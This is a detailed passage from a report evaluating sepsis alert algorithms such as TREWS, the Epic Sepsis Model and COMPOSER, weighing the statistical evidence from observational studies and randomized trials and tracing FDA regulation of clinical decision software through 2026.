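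The promptly confirmed group's organ function, measured by the SOFA score, also worsened less over the next 72 hours, and its survivors went home sooner. In patients whom the system had also marked as high risk when the alert appeared, the adjusted difference in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 8.3, so the data do not clearly separate this group from the rest. A larger gap in percentage points is also expected in a group with a higher death rate, even if the relative benefit is the same for everyone. These numbers do not fully support the study's conclusion that hospitals can identify, at the moment of the alert, the patients who would gain most.

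The adjustment accounted for age and other demographics, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results (including abnormal lactate) and severity of illness. In this kind of analysis, researchers generally fit a model that predicts death from these factors and each patient's group. They then compare the average predicted risk if every patient had been in one group with the average if every patient had been in the other.

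The adjustment shrank the gap by more than a quarter, so the patients without a prompt confirmation were, on balance, already more likely to die. This fits the adoption study's finding that clinicians more often dismissed correct alerts on severely ill patients. By lactate alone, however, the promptly confirmed patients looked sicker, since 75% of them had a level above 2 mmol/L, compared with 61% of the others.

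### Who was in the comparison group

The comparison group of 2,657 patients included some whose alert nobody opened in time and others whose alert a clinician dismissed or paused. The adoption study allows a rough estimate of the split. Among similar patients in that study, clinicians evaluated about 80% of alerts within three hours. If the same rate held here, around 1,300 of the 2,657 had a clinician who evaluated the alert in time but did not confirm it.

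In roughly half of the comparison group, the doctor disagreed with the alert, but the patient turned out to have sepsis by the study's criteria. So these cases were hard to recognize even with the alert, either because the usual signs were missing or because another serious illness hid them. Such patients may do worse for reasons unrelated to the alert. A slow response can also have causes that themselves affect survival, such as a short-staffed night shift.

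The three-hour window creates a smaller problem, which epidemiologists call immortal time bias. To be in the promptly confirmed group, a patient has to live long enough for someone to confirm the alert. A patient who collapses and dies 90 minutes after the alert, while the team is too busy to open the TREWS page, counts in the comparison group. Few patients die that fast, but twenty such deaths would add about 0.75 percentage points to the comparison group's mortality. The window also means that a patient whose alert a doctor confirmed after three hours and ten minutes counts as unconfirmed, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they should.

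The rule about antibiotics is harder to assess because it selects patients by something that happened after the alert. Once a doctor confirms sepsis, antibiotics nearly always follow, so almost everyone with a confirmed alert stays in the analysis, including mild cases. When nobody confirms the alert, a patient with a mild case may recover without antibiotics and drop out of the analysis. Suppose each group starts with 50 mild cases, of whom 4% die, and 50 serious ones, of whom 30% die, and that treatment makes no difference. In the confirmed group, everyone gets antibiotics, and 17 of 100 die. In the other group, all the serious cases eventually get antibiotics but only half of the mild ones do, so the analysis includes 75 patients, of whom 16 die. That is a death rate of 21%, more than four points higher than in the confirmed group.

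The example is hypothetical, and adjusting for severity at the time of the alert would remove part of the gap. The rule can also have the opposite effect, because it also excludes from the comparison group any patient whose sepsis everyone missed and who died untreated within a day. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

### A coin flip in place of an alert

*Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed published criticism, appeared as a preprint within weeks. It argued that the study credited TREWS with the results of care that was already under way. When a patient with possible sepsis reaches an emergency department, staff start ordering tests. If they're quick, they will probably also be quick to confirm an alert that appears while they are working and quick to give antibiotics, so the patient can do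 well for reasons unrelated to the alert. The critics thought TREWS was especially prone to this problem because it waited for signs that clinicians could verify, so its alerts tended to arrive during a workup.

To show that this could produce a difference in deaths, they took records of more than 650,000 emergency visits at the University of California San Diego and Grady Hospital and replaced the alert with repeated coin flips, starting at triage. The first heads counted as the alert. They put a random 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment into a "study" group. Everyone else went into the control group, including patients with no lactate result. As in the TREWS study, they kept only patients with sepsis whose first antibiotic came within 24 hours after the alert.

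The coin flips can't have affected who survived, since the researchers made them years after the patients had left the hospital. But in the San Diego data 3.3% of the study group died, against 6.4% of the controls, and at Grady 3.6% died, against 5.1%. The San Diego study group also received antibiotics sooner, after a median of 2.2 hours against 4.6. After adjustment for age, sex, chronic illness, lactate level, SIRS and SOFA, the controls still had 2.2 times the odds of dying in one dataset and 1.6 times in the other. The difference disappeared only when Nemati and colleagues also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all, because having one meant that somebody had thought to order the test.

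In September 2022, Adams, Henry and Saria replied for the TREWS team in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*. They first objected that no doctor would treat a random alarm as meaningful, so the model shows little about how doctors respond to a real one. They also said the critics had rediscovered the well-known finding that patients do better when staff recognize sepsis early.

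That second point supports the critics at least as much. If patients whose sepsis is recognized early do better with or without an alert, a group defined by early recognition will do better even if the alert had no effect. The study therefore needs evidence that the alert caused the early recognition.

The team's other response was more useful. They repeated the analysis with new variables for the time of day, how busy the unit was, how many alerts it was getting, and whether anyone had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert. Such orders are a fair sign that someone was already worried. For example, doctors seldom order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, unless they suspect a serious infection.

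| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood cultures | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The critics were right that staff were more often already working on the patients whose alerts they went on to confirm. But the critics badly exaggerated the difference, because they had built their study group so that every patient in it had a lactate result. The actual difference in lactate orders was nine percentage points.

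With the new variables, the difference in deaths fell but did not vanish.

| Analysis | Difference in deaths (percentage points) | Relative difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unadjusted | 4.6 | 24% |
| Published adjustment | 3.3 (1.7 to 5.1) | 18.2% |
| With prior orders and workload added | 2.7 (1.1 to 4.5) | 15.2% (6.3 to 23.7) |

Length of stay was still about nine hours shorter, and SOFA scores worsened by 0.22 points less. Measures of workload and time of day differed only slightly between the groups. Roy Adams had told Freethink that such factors had little effect on how clinicians responded, and these figures support his claim.

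Adams and colleagues concluded that the new variables made no substantive difference. That is fair about whether the result survives, but less reassuring about the size of the effect. Measured differences between the groups now account for about 40% of the original gap, and the variables used to represent suspicion are crude. A lactate order may mean that a doctor was alarmed, or that a triage nurse followed a checklist. The team acknowledge that nobody can directly measure how strongly a clinician suspected sepsis. Adjusting for a rough measure of suspicion moves the estimate by 0.6 points, and a precise one might well move it further.

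In most of the study's cases, a doctor was probably already looking for an infection when TREWS sent its alert. The study ensured only that the patients had not yet had antibiotics. For 63% of the 6,877 patients, someone had ordered blood cultures before the alert, and in the promptly confirmed group the order came an average of 1.2 hours before it. The alerts might still have sped up care, but these figures weaken Freethink's report that TREWS flagged thousands of cases before hospital staff had identified them.

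Two of the critics, Shamim Nemati and Supreeth Shashikumar, disclosed that they had co-founded a startup, Healcisio. So both sides of the exchange included people with commercial interests, and both papers were preprints.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

There will always be something that researchers did not measure, so it helps to ask how much it would have to matter. A standard tool for this is the E-value. If *R* is the ratio of the two groups' risks, with the larger on top, then

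$$E = R + \sqrt{R\,(R-1)}$$

An 18.2% lower risk makes *R* equal to 1/0.818, or 1.22, and the E-value is about 1.7. To explain away the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both prompt confirmation and death by risk ratios of about 1.7 each after the existing adjustment, or more for one if the other is weaker. For the weak end of the confidence interval, a 9.4% reduction, the E-value is about 1.44, so a factor of that strength could make the result indistinguishable from no effect. With the reply's smaller estimate, the two E-values are 1.6 and 1.3.

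Blood culture orders put these numbers in context. Before the alert, 48.6% of patients in the comparison group had no culture order, compared with 29.9% of those with a prompt confirmation, so lacking an order was 1.6 times as common in the comparison group. To explain the entire 18% reduction, a hidden factor with the same imbalance, such as not looking septic to an experienced eye, would have to make death nearly three times as likely. Making death about 1.7 times as likely would be enough to remove the result's statistical significance.

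A single factor is unlikely to have a threefold effect beyond the effects of age, vital signs, laboratory results and chronic illness. An effect of 1.7 is plausible, and several factors could have one that large. Hidden confounding could easily account for a good part of the 18%, but it would have to be unusually strong to account for all of it. The E-value also doesn't measure error from the three-hour window or the antibiotic rule, which could add to the bias from confounding.

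### Whether faster antibiotics could do this much

Another check is to estimate how much of the benefit could have come from earlier antibiotics, the obvious route. The two large studies from 2017 give an idea of how much the adoption study's 1.85 hours should have reduced deaths.

At the New York rate of about 0.7 percentage points of mortality an hour, the hours saved would lower mortality by about 1.3 points. At the Kaiser Permanente rate for severe sepsis, 0.4 points an hour, they would lower it by 0.7. Only the Kaiser estimate for septic shock, 1.8 points an hour, gives the 3.3 points that the TREWS study found, and the patients in that study can't all have been in shock. About 16% of them died, whereas septic shock kills more than 40% of patients under the 2016 definitions.

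This calculation is rough because it multiplies a median by an average and applies estimates from one set of hospitals to another. Prompt confirmation could also lead to fluids, closer monitoring or earlier surgery, which may help. Still, antibiotic timing seems to explain less than half of the difference in deaths. The rest would have to come from other improvements in care or from differences between the patients.

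### What 18% would mean if it were all real

Even if none of these objections holds and prompt confirmation of an alert does lower a patient's risk of death by 3.34 percentage points, deaths in the hospitals did not necessarily fall by 18%.

The benefit would apply to the 4,220 patients with a prompt confirmation and amount to about 141 deaths avoided. Roughly 1,126 of the 6,877 patients analyzed died. Without the benefit, about 1,267 would have died, so the reduction for the whole group is 11%. Across all 13,680 sepsis cases, the reduction would probably be smaller still, because the study provides no evidence of benefit for the half it left out.

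Even the figure of 141 is based on the assumption that without TREWS no doctor would have recognized any of these cases in time. For 2,958 of the 4,220, someone had ordered blood cultures before the alert. If the alert made the difference only for the other 1,262, the number of deaths avoided falls to about 42, or under 4% of deaths among the patients analyzed. That estimate is probably too low, since an alert can prompt a doctor who already suspects sepsis to act sooner. The number of lives saved depends heavily on what clinicians would have done without the software, and the study has no data on that.

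### Comparisons the researchers could have made

The study says that large randomized trials are needed to confirm the result. Suchi Saria told Undark that randomizing patients would have been difficult because of safety concerns. Shariat agreed, but thought the data were less rigorous without randomization. A hospital that believes its software detects a deadly condition will hesitate to withhold the warnings for half of its patients. Mark Sendak, who works on a competing system at Duke University, told Scientific American that trials of such tools are extremely hard to design. He praised the TREWS team for studying their tool in practice, and hoped for more standardized trials with partners who have no stake in the results.

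The safety argument, though, assumes that the alerts work, which a trial would test. The alerts could also do harm by encouraging unnecessary treatment, a risk Shariat raised too. The five hospitals started using TREWS at different times between late 2017 and May 2019, so choosing the order at random would have allowed a randomized comparison without delaying the rollout. Other teams have since run randomized trials of sepsis alerts.

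A simpler option was to compare deaths before and after each launch, which would at least include patients treated without the system. But *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that a before-and-after study can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because death rates may already have been falling, hospitals often improve several things at once, and the mix of patients changes. Sepsis care was also changing in these years under pressure from Medicare's quality measure. Comparing patients within the same period avoids differences between years, but it compares patients whose doctors agreed with the alert to patients whose doctors did not, which may be a worse problem.

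The published analysis doesn't compare patients with and without a visible alert. The study could have done this by comparing patients whom TREWS flagged silently in the run-up to each launch with those it flagged openly afterwards, whatever their doctors did with the alert. Changes over time could still have distorted the result, and the silent periods may have been too short to include enough deaths.

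### How other papers report it

Specialists disagree about what the study shows. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rated it at serious risk of bias from confounding, because clinicians probably respond faster when patients are more obviously sick or infected, or when shifts are better staffed, and each of these affects survival by itself. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* calls the result an association and adds that confounding may remain.

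Other papers are less cautious. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* says the study "demonstrated" that acting on alerts within three hours reduced deaths, and calls it rare evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a "prospective multisite trial," which many readers will take to mean a randomized one. "Prospective" means only that the researchers collected data as staff used the system, instead of running it on old records. That is a strength because it shows how clinicians responded to live alerts, but it doesn't make the two groups of patients alike.

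## Other sepsis algorithms and what trials of alerts found, 2017 to 2026

Far more hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model than have used TREWS. Epic Systems released the model in 2018 as an add-on to its electronic health record software. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it. Outside researchers have since tested it repeatedly.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

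Epic fitted the original model, a weighted sum of items from the patient's record, to data from three health organizations. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff see an alert, and Epic suggests a value between 5 and 8.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

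Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis starts. A Michigan researcher said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Billing codes don't reliably show the hour of onset, so a score that rises after the diagnosis can be counted as a prediction.

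### What the 87%, 63% and 53% measure

A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), studied this timing problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score each patient reached before a cutoff, then repeated this with progressively earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or blood cultures, any of which suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

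| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the order for blood cultures | 0.53 | not given | 6% |
| Before the first of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Later accounts have misreported these numbers, which are areas under the curve. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients "in 87% of cases," and that this fell to 63% and then 53%. The original paper gives the middle figure as 0.62. An area of 0.87 means that if you pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the patient with sepsis has the higher score 87% of the time. The share of cases that the model caught fell from 79% to 20%.

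With the earliest cutoff, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This is a serious failing because in 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when their hospital used the model.

### Learning from the doctor instead of the patient

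The usual explanation is label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict. The original Epic model's inputs include antibiotic orders. In past records, patients who have just been put on antibiotics are much more likely to have sepsis, so a model fitted to those records gives the orders a lot of weight. This makes the model look accurate in tests on past records, but on the ward its score jumps after a doctor has ordered the drug, when the alert is no longer useful.

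Leakage probably explains only part of the decline in the Epic model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first order suggesting sepsis. Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it relied on doctors' behavior. But the comparison model, which could not copy the doctors, was also close to useless before that first order. Records contain less information early in a stay. They held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when doctors placed the first order suggesting sepsis, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria.

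Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records usually count a patient as infected only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed therefore goes into the training data as a patient without sepsis. A model fitted to such data partly predicts what doctors will do, even if antibiotics aren't among its inputs.

The timing of that definition is also a problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians probably think of sepsis sooner when reading a case description for a survey than during a busy shift. Still, an algorithm that flags sepsis three or four hours before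 the official onset may not be any earlier than a good doctor.

TREWS avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it doesn't use antibiotics as an input, but its other inputs can still reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Most patients in the TREWS mortality study already had an order for blood cultures when the alert came, so a test like Kamran's would be very informative for TREWS.

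### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, whereas the original calculated a single weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still had the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

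They tested the new version at four health systems that had retrained and deployed it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a retrained version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version, also silently, at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The table gives their results per encounter under Sepsis-3 or a close variant.

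| Test | Encounters | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

A 2025 test by Currey and Tarabichi in emergency departments, which Tuttle and colleagues cite, got 0.90 on 35,076 visits.

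The new version is clearly better than the old one. At the four health systems, the original model's area under the curve was 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct at the same sensitivity. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, a test the original had failed badly, the new version's area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

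The results at Mass General Brigham were more mixed. Excluding scores recorded after the orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order cut the area under the curve from 0.89 to 0.75. Lactate orders also accounted for the false benefit in Nemati and colleagues' coin-flip experiment.

These figures overstate the model's performance. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most such patients are easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75. The sensitivity figures also leave out between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count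 was not back yet. Those patients became septic too early for the model to help.

Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that evaluations usually use only each patient's highest score. Staff see a stream of scores, any of which can set off an alert. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether a high score meant sepsis in the next eight hours, the area under the curve dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the area to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

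The two larger studies also evaluated individual predictions and found much higher areas, 0.75 to 0.86, for sepsis within four to 12 hours. Retraining may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which probably lowered their result. Most sepsis in their hospitals appeared within 12 hours of arrival, and the model gave its high scores mostly at the start of a stay, so pooling predictions from all hours raises the area partly because of timing alone.

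TREWS is still more precise by published figures. It and Epic's model at Mass General Brigham each caught 82% of sepsis encounters, but about one in four of the encounters TREWS flagged met the criteria for sepsis, compared with one in nine for Epic's model. However, the TREWS figures come from its own developers and use a different definition of sepsis, which can affect the results. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores and patients, the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. None of these tests of Epic's revised model measured whether it saves lives.

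### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

Researchers at the University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER, one of the algorithms with a published effect on deaths. It labels doubtful cases as indeterminate instead of raising an alarm (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*). Supreeth Shashikumar and Shamim Nemati, two critics of the TREWS study, helped create COMPOSER.

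*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, comparing those treated in two emergency departments before nurses began to receive the model's alerts with those treated afterward. After the alerts began, in-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower (interval 0.3 to 3.5) than a separate statistical model predicted from the earlier period, a relative reduction of 17%.

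This is close to the 18% in the TREWS study, but it counts every patient with sepsis in the later period, whether or not anyone acted on the alert. It is still a before-and-after comparison, and the period with alerts lasted only 145 days, compared with 705 days before. If patients arrived at a steady rate, about 1,060 came in the later period, so a difference of 1.9 points is about 20 deaths. A milder winter for infections or a change in staffing could produce a difference of that size.

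### The first randomized trial

Random assignment deals with these problems, and trials of sepsis alerts have used it since at least 2017. In that year, *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm on patient survival*, by Shimabukuro, Barton and Feldman, reported a trial in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The hospital's existing rule-based detector monitored all 142 patients. An algorithm from the company Dascena also monitored the 67 in the experimental group, and a high score triggered a phone call to the nurse in charge.

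Six of the 67 patients died in the hospital (9.0%), compared with 16 of the 75 controls (21.3%), a relative reduction of 58%. Their average stay was 10.3 days, compared with 13.0 for the controls.

This effect would be extraordinary if real, but the trial is too small to establish it. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which ignore the possibility that the alerts did harm and so halve the p-value. With the usual two-tailed test, the p-value for length of stay, the trial's main outcome, rises from 0.042 to 0.084 and is no longer significant. The result for deaths would still be significant, at about 0.035, but one more death in the experimental group would have changed that. The corresponding author worked for Dascena.

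Other small trials provide less evidence about survival. Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) ran a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns groups instead of individuals, in an emergency department in Thailand. Al-Juhani and colleagues report that 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour of triage with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60% under standard care. This supports the claim that alerts speed up treatment, though the gain of eight percentage points is modest. Sjövall and Persson (2022) randomized 305 patients in Malmö, Sweden, for *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, but they designed their trial to check an algorithm's accuracy.

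### Trials with no clear benefit

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports on a system that paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss part of the standard three-hour treatment. The hospital turned the pages on and off in alternating weeks. In the paging weeks, 22.7% of 670 patients received the full treatment, compared with 17.1% of 707 in the other weeks. Death rates were almost identical, at 8.4% and 8.3%. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on survival, and since doctors already suspected sepsis, it tested reminders more than detection. But it does show that more patients can receive the full treatment without a visible drop in deaths. Earlier randomized trials of alerts for general deterioration on hospital wards had also found no significant difference in outcomes.

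### SCREEN

The largest trial is SCREEN, which Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. It covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert, which did not use machine learning, went off when a patient showed two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state.

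SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, which the staggered launch of TREWS would also have allowed. The alert first ran silently on every ward. The wards then switched to visible alerts in random order until all had switched. During the rollout, researchers could compare wards that had switched with wards that had not.

Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients died in the hospital within 90 days when alerts were visible, and 3.1% when they were silent. After adjustment for time period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (risk ratio 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93), according to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial.

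Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the journal article for leaving the raw difference out of its conclusions and not considering whether the effect is big enough to matter. The complaint about reporting is fair, but the raw difference is not a better estimate than the adjusted one. In a stepped-wedge trial, patients with visible alerts come mostly from the later months, which in this trial fell during the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. The patients with visible alerts were also more likely to have weakened immune systems. The adjusted result implies that roughly 3.7% of them would have died without the alerts, instead of the 3.2% who did.

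That is plausible, but the whole benefit then depends on how well the statistical model separated the effects of the alerts from those of the pandemic. The trial also lost data whenever a ward became a COVID-19 intensive care unit. Because chance decided when each ward started receiving alerts, SCREEN is better evidence that alerts can save lives than any before-and-after study. It is still much weaker evidence than a trial that shows a benefit before adjustment.

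The other outcomes were mixed. With visible alerts, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, and those of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher. An alert seems unlikely to cause kidney failure, so these results may mean that the adjustment did not fully account for sicker patients in the later months. If so, it could also have underestimated the benefit of the alerts.

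Columbia University has since run another trial, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, which the registry lists as completed. It compares sending alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, and to both. The alerts are based on a count of SIRS signs, so the trial will provide more evidence on whom to notify than on algorithms like TREWS.

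### Pooling the studies

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies covering 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). One of the paper's tables misprints the ratio as 0.71.

Only one of the 22 studies was a randomized trial, with 598 patients, about 3% of the total. Nearly all the others were observational, and many were before-and-after comparisons. Several also chose their patients by discharge diagnosis, so if an alert led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if the alert saved no lives.

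Ten of the studies had no automated alert, and staff notified each other themselves, for example with an announcement in the department. The risk ratio was 0.78 (0.67 to 0.92) for electronic alerts alone and 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07) for manual ones. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

Other reviews have not settled whether alerts reduce deaths. In *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis* (2019), the pooled effect on deaths was indistinguishable from zero, even after the reviewers added a machine-learning study that reported a 60% reduction. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022) found fewer deaths with alerts, and possibly a further advantage for machine learning. The benefit was weaker in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. That makes the 58% reduction in San Francisco's intensive care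 units seem even less likely to be real.

Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise but can't remove a bias that most of them share. The interval of 0.71 to 0.91 accounts only for chance variation, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Whether alerts lead to unnecessary antibiotics

When most alerts are false, many patients could get antibiotics they don't need even if clinicians are only slightly more likely to treat after an alert. Before SCREEN, at least one study had linked a hospital's electronic sepsis alert to more antibiotic use and more *C. difficile* infections.

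The SCREEN trial provides the best randomized evidence on whether sepsis alerts increase antibiotic use, and its results are mixed. Among patients who set off an alert, 80.8% started a new antibiotic during their ward stay when the alert was visible, compared with 72.2% when it was silent. But a smaller share of patients set off an alert in the visible group, so patients who both set off an alert and started a new antibiotic made up 11.8% of all ward patients in that group, compared with 12.7% in the silent group. The average number of days without antibiotics was nearly the same in both groups, at 83.8 and 83.9 out of 90.

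New *C. difficile* infections were rare but somewhat more common with visible alerts, at 186 cases compared with 147. The adjusted odds were 30% higher (interval 3% to 65%). But new infections or colonizations with multidrug-resistant bacteria were less common with visible alerts, the opposite of what heavier antibiotic use should cause. A small harm seems likely, but the trial doesn't show that alerts led to a large overall increase in prescribing.

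The smaller trials found no increase either. In San Francisco, 46% of patients in the algorithm group and 52% of controls received antibiotics, though treated patients in the algorithm group got them 2.76 hours sooner on average. In the paging trial, doctors stopped antibiotics early for 35.1% of patients in the group with pages and 33.4% in the group without. More than two-thirds of patients in both groups had no positive culture. Negative cultures don't rule out infection, but these figures suggest that doctors treat many people for sepsis who turn out not to have it, with or without an alert.

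None of this settles the question for TREWS, since neither of its 2022 studies measured unnecessary prescribing.

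## How sepsis software came under FDA review, 2022 to 2026

American hospitals used sepsis alerts for years before the FDA reviewed any of them. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, and five adopted TREWS, without a federal check of the software's accuracy. Until 2022, it was debatable whether the law required one.

### When advice from software is a medical device

In American law, software can be a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

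- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

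A program that warns a doctor about two drugs that interact can pass easily, because the doctor can look up the interaction. A sepsis alert also uses the patient's record and warns a clinician, but it is harder to classify because nobody at the bedside can check a risk score calculated from 115 items.

The FDA treated sepsis alerts as devices in its final guidance of 28 September 2022, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces. Software failed the third condition for exemption from device regulation if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a specific diagnosis, and a risk score for a particular disease counted as a diagnosis. The FDA's list of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) quotes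 a headline from the health news outlet STAT: "FDA says AI tools to warn of sepsis should be regulated as devices."

The FDA's main worry was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor may follow a wrong alert, or overlook a sick patient because no alert appeared. The agency argued that people question a single answer less than a list of options, and that urgency leaves them less time to check the software's answer. Some clinicians who used TREWS had the same concern about their colleagues.

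Lawyers for the industry objected. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that the exemption was much narrower than in the FDA's 2019 draft. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) argues that part of the new reading was narrower than Congress intended. McCarty's *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026) says the document set a "dismal record for pushback."

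FDA guidance describes the agency's interpretation of the law but does not bind companies, so the 2022 document did not take any product off the market. When the FDA authorized the first sepsis tool in 2024, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using others the agency had not reviewed.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made changes this large without asking for public comment.

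The revision is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA also removed most of the wording that made time-critical software fail the third condition, and deleted a leftover reference in a correction on 29 January.

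Sepsis alerts are still on the list of devices, and time-critical software still fails the fourth condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. In one of the new examples, the FDA will not enforce its rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The Bayesian Health software also predicts 24 hours ahead.

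In the FDA's examples, software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration also fails the first condition, because repeated readings form a pattern.

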